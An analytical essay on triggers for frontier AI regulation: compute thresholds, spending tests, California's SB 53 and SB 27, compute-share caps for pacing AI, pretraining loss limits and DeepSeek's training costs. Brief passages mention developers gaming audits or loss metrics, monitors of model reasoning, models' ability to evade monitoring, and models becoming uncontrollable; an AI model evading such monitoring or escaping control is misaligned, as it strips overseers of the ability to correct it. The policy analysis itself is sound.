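Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for federal legislation, the same as the EU's. Unlike a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, this would cover any Claude model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal AI safety law in late November, citing the risks of biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of human control.

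David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that the lower threshold would raise costs for smaller developers. Large companies can afford compliance more easily, so the rule might help them against their rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* also reports his view that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That is more than ten times what McCandlish reported for most Claude models. Both could be right if Sacks meant the very largest models, but a threshold based on those would miss many others that are nearly as capable.

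A rough calculation shows how small a developer the proposal might affect. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its rated speed. At 40% of that speed, which is typical of a large training run, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the final run costs about $14 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million.

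Denain and Wu found that the final run accounted for 10% to 23% of research computing at three companies. If that range applies, a developer at the lower threshold would spend roughly $60 million to $140 million in total. That is far more than a university group or new start-up can usually afford, but a medium-sized company could easily afford it. Sacks's argument is therefore reasonable for smaller rivals, but much less so for independent developers with little money.

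The size of the burden depends on the duties attached to the threshold. A short report after an incident costs little, but outside evaluators could be a serious expense for a medium-sized company. Many developers that sell in Europe already face a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which reduces the extra cost of an American one. But the objection will grow stronger as computing becomes cheaper, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP will cost less than $14 million and the same threshold will apply to smaller and smaller companies.

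Lawmakers can reduce this problem by adding a spending test alongside the compute threshold. Two California bills introduced on 7 December take different approaches. AB 1, from Bauer-Kahan, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and place independent evaluators inside companies, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. SB 27 would limit how much of their computing power the largest developers may devote to AI research. It would apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). This spending test would exempt the smaller developers that Sacks is concerned about.

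### Rich developers under a compute threshold

McCandlish's statement supports only part of the argument that cheap technology escapes rules based on size. Powerful models did fall below a threshold meant to catch them, but the argument also requires that a great many actors can afford the technology, and Anthropic is one of the richest AI developers in the world. So is OpenAI, whether or not the models that hacked Hugging Face were below the threshold.

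A wealthy developer can stay under a compute threshold because the law counts only a small part of its computing. A company might perform 10²⁷ FLOP of research computing in a year and use 10% of it for final training runs. If it divides that 10% equally between two models, each counts as 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of California's threshold. The company has still done twenty times as much computing as the law counts for either model. A small company that could afford only the final run would lack the experiments the larger one used to decide what to train.

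Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 is a closer comparison than the imagined rockets, because inspectors regularly visited the right site but saw only its declared buildings. Similarly, California officials know who Anthropic and OpenAI are and where they are, but the compute threshold limits what the law requires these companies to disclose.

This kind of failure is fairly easy to repair. A legislature can lower the threshold, count more of a developer's computing toward it, or base the duties on the company instead of the model. Cheap access would be harder to address, because each reduction in the threshold would cover more small developers and still work only temporarily. At the rates of improvement Barnett cites, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress in training methods at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. Showing that access had become cheap would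 require a developer with a small total budget to match the leading models without relying on their makers' work.

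## Revenue, spending and measured capability as other triggers

SB 53 already has a capital threshold, which applies in addition to its compute threshold. The law places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model (one using more than 10²⁶ FLOP) and whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because a company has to meet both conditions, the revenue test exempts small companies from these duties but doesn't extend them to rich developers whose models stay below the compute threshold.

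According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has only the basic duties of publication and incident reporting. A developer with revenue above that must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A company that has never trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has none of these duties, even if it earns billions. This gap matters because McCandlish said that some Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

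Lawmakers added the revenue test to spare start-ups. They first set it at $100 million, as a California Assembly analysis records, and later raised it to $500 million in response to opponents. But revenue doesn't measure a company's ability to train a model. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale yet would have only the lighter duties.

Some bills have used the cost of the training run as a trigger instead. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost at least $100 million in compute, and New York's RAISE Act had a similar condition until amendments removed it in March 2026. A fixed dollar threshold allows larger training runs to go uncovered as chips become cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, but if the price fell below about $1.44, the same run would cost less than $100 million and would not be covered.

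### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to companies instead of models. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. It did much better than other models in mathematics and coding, without the huge increase in training compute that many people had expected. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in both, and it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

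Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a company might quietly abolish an internal check. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as a single large one. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its controls fail, whereas a medicine that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because the manufacturer changes its procedures.

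Their sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. Because the rule counts planned spending, it would cover a new laboratory before it had trained a model or earned any revenue. The law would also not have to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly modify and combine old ones. A company would disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities in whatever it was training, storing or running.

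A spending test would cover a wealthy developer whose models stay under a compute threshold. A company that performs 10²⁷ FLOP of research computing in a year, but uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the final training run of each of its two models, has no duties under SB 53. At $2 per chip-hour, its computing alone costs about $1.4 billion, so the sample rule would apply. The rule would still apply if better training methods lowered the company's costs, as long as it spent the savings on more research.

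The table applies both rules to some imaginary developers.

| Developer | SB 53 | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|
| Company spending $2 billion, all models below 10²⁶ FLOP | No duties | Covered |
| Start-up spending $1.5 billion, no revenue, one model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Efficient company spending $100 million, models near 10²⁵ FLOP | No duties | Not covered |
| Group adapting a model it downloaded | No duties | Not covered |
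| Another country's state laboratory | Out of reach | Out of reach |

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the objection that companies might split their research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, such splitting would also be easy to notice.

The other objection is that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers far behind the frontier. The low training costs reported by the Chinese company DeepSeek have made this easier to imagine. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this objection. They worry that strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, and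 would still regulate the largest companies because some dangers will come mainly from the most advanced systems. Their proposal is therefore a good answer to the failure shown in McCandlish's figures, but it does not resolve the argument about cheap technology.

Lowering the spending threshold would reach some smaller developers, but it would also cover many harmless ones. As computing gets cheaper, compute thresholds also cover many harmless developers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 will by 2030. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect leading companies' spending to change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would need to revise a spending test less often.

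### Capping the share of compute used for research

A law that identifies the largest developers by their spending can also restrict how they use their computers. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" AI, that is, controlling how soon it reaches a given level of capability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, responded in August with *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which sets out measures the United States could take alone.

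One proposed option would make each company devote at least 70% of its compute to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including more capable models. Auditors would check that the company published nearly all the code and results from the safety share, on the theory that it would not want to show its rivals how to build better models. This way, auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. The government would also measure capabilities and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow.

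Another option would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training finished before using it for AI research. The most ambitious option would limit risk directly, for example to less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A 1% monthly risk would add up to about 11% over a year, and assessors would have to agree on how to estimate the risk.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published in November for the AI Futures Project, describes a more detailed scheme. A company would log every job on its chips, work out which jobs helped to make AI more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their example, the share of compute used for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share serving customers rises to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from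 January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration once AI takes over AI research) by one year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster and would use it to arrange something more lasting.

If a cap limits only the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, the amount of research can still grow as the company acquires more compute. A company that cut that share from 66% to 20% would be doing as much capabilities research as before once its total compute reached 3.3 times its original level, which would take about 21 months if its compute doubled every year. The cap would still slow research compared with having no cap, but the percentage would have to keep falling as compute grew to hold the amount of research steady.

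The scheme also depends on honest classification. A company could describe capabilities research as safety work, or do some of it on computers that the auditor never sees. The longer online version, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), concedes that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argues that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%. Such auditing is much harder than checking a revenue figure, and it is feasible only because the rule would apply to so few companies.

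### SB 27

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would write some of these ideas into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Its $1 billion spending test counts computing and staff pay over the previous 12 months. A company that meets this test and has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would have to publish monthly reports on how it divides its compute.

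From April 2027 the bill would also cap the percentage of compute that such a company uses for frontier research. The company would have to wait for a set period after each change to a frontier model before using the model to automate AI research, although it could sell access to it in the meantime. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the waiting period, so nobody can say how much it would slow development. From July 2027 Cal OES could impose other limits on the pace of progress or require a minimum amount of compute for safety.

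Even with the spending test, the bill still depends on training compute. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, point out that the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models. A new model just under the threshold might outperform the older, larger models that the company could use after waiting several months.

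The $1 billion test, too, counts only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company spent $3 billion on research but $2.2 billion of it went to models below the threshold, only $800 million would count and the company would escape the cap. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

They also worry about outsourcing. A start-up could use a leading company's newest model for AI research without waiting, and none of its work would count toward the leading company's cap. The leading company might then get the results. Independent checks on the compute reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and each company could choose how to measure its own computing power.

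Mowshowitz also endorses the bill, though he says he would have thought it too risky a year earlier. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, had mixed feelings about it because of the caps on shares of compute. Congress could prevent the bill from taking effect. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a draft federal law, not yet formally introduced, would override state rules on AI model development for three years.

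### Triggers based on capability

A law could instead apply to any model that can do something dangerous, whatever it cost to make. The EU's AI Act does this in part, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets developers argue that their own models lack those capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal agency write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a rule could cover a small, efficient model that both a compute threshold and a spending test would miss.

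Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a capability trigger would discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. The public currently relies on these developers for most of what it knows about the risks. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Lawmakers want regulation partly to learn what models can do, but a capability trigger would require much of that knowledge before the regulation could apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a cautious version of the trigger for models that clearly show some very dangerous ability.

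In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that developers already calculate. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by their pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. To find the loss, researchers give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability, pᵢ, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

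loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.70 to about 50%. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, equal to e raised to the power of the loss.

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Under a proposal quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, developers would agree on limits based on loss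 and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

This proposal deals with one of the main weaknesses of a compute threshold. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model may drop below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but its loss stays the same.

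### Kaplan's reply

Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve and a partly critical response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure the effects of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

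oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures behind this objection. The capability index combines performance across many tasks, and the numerical losses are for OpenAI's models only, because each company measures loss on its own code.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about the same | 133 |
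| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning.

These examples are fairly old, and loss may have become more informative since. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that although OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, their loss changed little, and that it then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. A limit on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 but might have caught more of it in 2026. Adopting the limit could make loss less informative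 again. Kaplan warns that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

Developers could also manipulate the figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. It would have the worst possible score but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but a company could alter its training data or method in subtler ways, and it may be unclear whether a given change counts as cheating.

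Even when measured honestly, losses are hard to compare across models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. The loss per token would be 0.90 for a model that divides the passage into 100 tokens, but 0.69 for one that divides it into 130, which is inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. A regulator could avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared test text.

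Larsen and colleagues are more concerned that while companies wait at the limit, their researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large model. If the limit then ended, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. They still favour the proposal, preferably with restrictions on that research too. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

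### Models that nobody has declared

A capability test is useful only if the regulator knows the model exists. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable public model, 机器之心 reported. Pachocki's chart also included an unreleased model. Outsiders could compare these models with earlier ones only because the two companies chose to publish the results.

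A government could require capability test results from Anthropic and OpenAI, since it knows who they are, and a spending threshold would help it find other companies of that size. It would have no similar way to find a small developer that had trained a capable model cheaply. It could download public open-weight models and test them itself, but someone who had privately modified one to make it more dangerous would have little reason to submit it for testing.

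## DeepSeek and the falling cost of training

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a capable model trained cheaply. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) put the training cost at $5.576 million. A month after releasing V3, the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. If a newcomer could match the leading American companies for a few million dollars, the argument about cheap technology would apply to AI much more directly than the Claude figures suggest.

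### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek reached its figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. Almost all of those chip-hours went to pretraining, which took less than two months on 2,048 chips.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. Only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual approximation gives

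6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the EU's compute threshold and about a thirtieth of California's.

The low compute that DeepSeek reported for its final training run is plausible, though some people doubted it, and is consistent with known relationships between compute and model size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of this size and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what the company reported.

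DeepSeek says the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries. The rental price spreads the cost of the chips over many users, but a company that wanted its own cluster would have to pay the full cost. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure. The published hours also exclude the training of the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning.

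Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what the failed experiments cost. If the final run accounted for 10% to 23% of research computing, as Denain and Wu found at three other companies, the total cost would be $24 million to $56 million at the same rental price. Many companies but few individuals could afford that.

DeepSeek was not short of money, either. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes its chief executive as saying that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. The company's main constraint was a choke point in chip supply, which it partly got around by using its chips more efficiently.

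### The comparison with American models

The clearest comparison in 2024 was with Meta's Llama 3.1, because Meta had published its figures. The largest version, released five months before V3, took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips to train, eleven times as many as V3, and performed about as well or worse. An elevenfold improvement in five months would be more than 300-fold a year, far above any serious estimate of progress, so Llama 3.1 was probably inefficient for its time.

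By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was also comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though slightly behind Sonnet in software engineering. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published the compute used to train its model. GPT-4, a more familiar benchmark, reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. V3 cost about one-eighteenth as much 21 months later, a fall of roughly fivefold a year. The two figures may not cover the same expenses, but a decline that large is unremarkable when methods and chips are both improving.

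Leading companies have since spent more on training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. Cost has grown more slowly than compute because each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance every year. If the price of renting compute has fallen at the same rate, repeating V3's training run in December 2026 would cost about $2.5 million.

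Companies rarely disclose what a current frontier training run costs, and rough estimates differ widely. Sacks says leading models use 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost $1.4 billion at $2 per H100-hour. GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million, and 3.5-fold annual growth from that figure gives about $10 billion for late 2026. That is probably too high for most models. McCandlish says most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost under $140 million each at the same H100 price.

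According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of its rated speed, it could in principle repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in an hour and a half.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. It rises when developers find better designs, training procedures or data. V3's mixture-of-experts design, for example, lets a model have many parameters without using all of them on every token. Cheaper chips are a separate source of savings because they lower the price of each operation rather than the number of operations needed.

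The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and fitted an equation for a model's loss:

loss = A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and t the time in years since a reference date. The other values are estimated from the data. The rates a and b describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year. The paper's central result is that this compute halves every 8.4 months, so a + b is about 0.99 and the yearly factor is about 2.7, which people usually round to 3.

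Ho and colleagues' estimate of the halving time is very uncertain, with a range of about 5 to 14 months. Their equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given moment, which is plainly untrue. It also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning used to train models such as o1 and R1.

Anson Ho returned to the question in 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. After reviewing the published estimates, he gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, including improvements made after pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and warns that his guess might change from one day to the next.

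Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method, grouping models released between 2023 and 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then drew a line through them. The slope of the line shows how fast the required compute fell. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60-fold.

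This method measures how quickly followers catch up, which is what matters for access, but not how quickly better methods advance the frontier. Catching up may be faster than advancing the frontier because followers already know that something is possible and can learn from the leaders' models.

For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it seven and a half months later. That is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. But the newer model was more expensive to run because it wrote much longer answers, and without the reasoning training the two were about equally capable. Some of the compute saved in training was therefore used to run the model instead.

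A critic of Scher's analysis thought the method unreliable because the yearly factor ranged from about 2 at one score to about 30,000 at another. Later models may also do better on benchmarks because their developers trained for them. Scher agreed that no single number deserved much confidence, and gave an overall guess of 20-fold with a range of 2 to 200. They disagreed less about the future than about the method, as the critic forecast a fall of about thirteenfold over the next year.

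Other approaches produce lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the prices companies charge to run open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and inferred a gain of about threefold a year. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Gundlach reports the lowest figure in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. With the data and model size held fixed, progress was about 1.6-fold a year.

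| Source | Yearly fall in compute | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Small models with fixed data and size |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold | Prices for running open models |
| Epoch AI | about 10-fold | Best guess for all training |
| Scher | 16-fold or 60-fold | Catching up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 |

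The range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites comes from three of these sources. Much of the spread arises because the sources measure different quantities. A follower who can use better data, reasoning training and other companies' models will progress faster than one who can only improve the design.

### Gains that need scale

All these estimates assume that an improvement helps large and small developers equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Suppose an old method needs compute C to reach some result and a new method needs only C ÷ f(C). If f(C) is always 2, every developer saves half the compute, but if f(C) grows with C, larger developers save a larger share.

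They first removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time, to measure how much more compute it needed without each one. Most improvements had cut the compute needed by less than half, and together they had cut it by less than a factor of ten. The savings hardly changed with scale.

The exception was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In these experiments, its advantage over the LSTM was about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the advantage is about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text also helped more at large scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

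At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, all the algorithmic improvements combined may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 in a decade, less than hardware improved over the same time. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

This does little to weaken the case for cheap access, because a "small" run in the study is tiny by the standards of AI regulation. A run of 10²³ FLOP is larger than the 2023 level at which the study finds the enormous gains, so anyone who can afford one today can use a transformer and receive nearly all the benefit. Dependence on scale would protect against small developers only if the *next* important methods worked well at 10²⁶ FLOP and poorly at 10²³.

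*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop adding to capability once a developer lacks the compute to exploit them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. A small developer could not easily have discovered them, but it could copy them once someone else had published the results.

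The experiments behind the finding were also small. The largest used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with the older design used less than 10¹⁷, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments did not test improvements in data, and the study stops at 2023.

Ho suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the models' designs don't differ enough to account for that. Better data could help small developers as well as large ones, but it can be expensive to produce. One supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

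### From 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOP

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls from C₀ to C₀ ÷ gᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to a smaller amount, C₁, gives

years = log(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ log(g)

A capability might first need 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, and later need only 10²³. A single server with eight H100 chips, running at 40% of its rated speed, performs about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and would reach 10²³ FLOP in just under a year. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, eight chips would take about 1.2 years. Renting the server for a year costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so a company, a university department or a fairly wealthy person could pay for it.

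| Yearly factor | Years to 10²⁵ FLOP | Years to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The training run would add another year, but cheaper chips would shorten the wait. If chips keep offering 49% more performance per dollar each year, the price of the run would fall a thousandfold in 4.6 years instead of 6.3 at the threefold rate, and in 2.6 years instead of 3 at the tenfold rate.

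These dates are illustrative, because the formula assumes the same rate over time and at every scale, which past rates give little reason to expect. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer. A fast historical trend may mostly reflect one old breakthrough that became more valuable as companies used more compute.

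If progress continued for two years at the highest rate, 60-fold a year, matching DeepSeek-V3 would take less than 10²¹ FLOP, and the final run would cost about $700 with today's cheaper chips, which is hard to believe. The cost would be about $280,000 at threefold a year and about $25,000 at tenfold, which are at least conceivable. The 60-fold rate may describe a short period in which developers everywhere adopted reasoning training, but it is a poor guide to the next several years.

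A thousandfold reduction in training compute would also require a model to perform as well with roughly one-thirtieth of the parameters and training text, if developers follow the common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP suits a model of about 900 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²³ FLOP suits one of about 29 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The smaller model may never hold as much factual knowledge, although a model could be dangerous in one field without knowing much about others.

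The calculation also assumes that the follower knows the best methods and has good data and skilled staff. DeepSeek described its methods in detail, but many leading companies no longer do. An ordinary small developer could therefore have to wait much longer than the table suggests, though a former employee of a leading company might not have to wait as long.

### Who gains from better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes both an access effect that helps small developers and a performance effect that also helps the biggest spenders.

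Suppose a leading company trains with 10²⁷ FLOP and a small developer with 10²³, and training methods become ten times more efficient each year for both. After three years, the small developer can do what once took 10²⁶ FLOP, and the leader can do what would have taken 10³⁰. The small developer now has a capability that only rich companies used to have, but it is still behind by a factor of 10,000 in compute. If the leader's compute also grows fivefold a year, the gap after three years is more than a millionfold.

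Pilz and colleagues also expect leading companies to increase their advantage in other ways, such as hiring more researchers, keeping discoveries secret, and designing their own chips. A larger gap in compute does not always mean a larger gap in usefulness, because returns can diminish even on tasks without a ceiling. Still, most dangerous capabilities would probably appear first in the leaders' models.

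The exceptions are specialised models that need little compute from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, three orders of magnitude less than OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year. A similar tool for designing pathogens would fall far below any compute threshold now in law, even if training became no more efficient.

### Fixed and relative danger

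The leaders' advantage is reassuring if a model's danger depends on how it compares with the models that defenders have. Computer security is the most promising example. If the strongest model can find a software flaw, the company that owns the model can help repair the flaw before someone with a weaker model discovers it. Leading companies can also run many more copies, which gives them an advantage even when the models are about equally good.

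For this defence to work, someone has to pay for the repairs and install them, and a company may need legal permission before its model can enter other people's networks. The defenders' lead would be largest against individuals and much smaller against a hostile state with its own large data centres.

If danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the leaders' advantage is much less useful. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen remains dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In such cases, as with Bostrom's single-release pathogen, the number of people with access matters more than how far their models lag behind the frontier.

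The same problem would arise if models became uncontrollable at some fixed level of capability. A leading company might recognise the danger and refuse to train such a model, but every year of progress would let more developers make one. The company could not safely rely on an even stronger model for defence if it could not control that model either.

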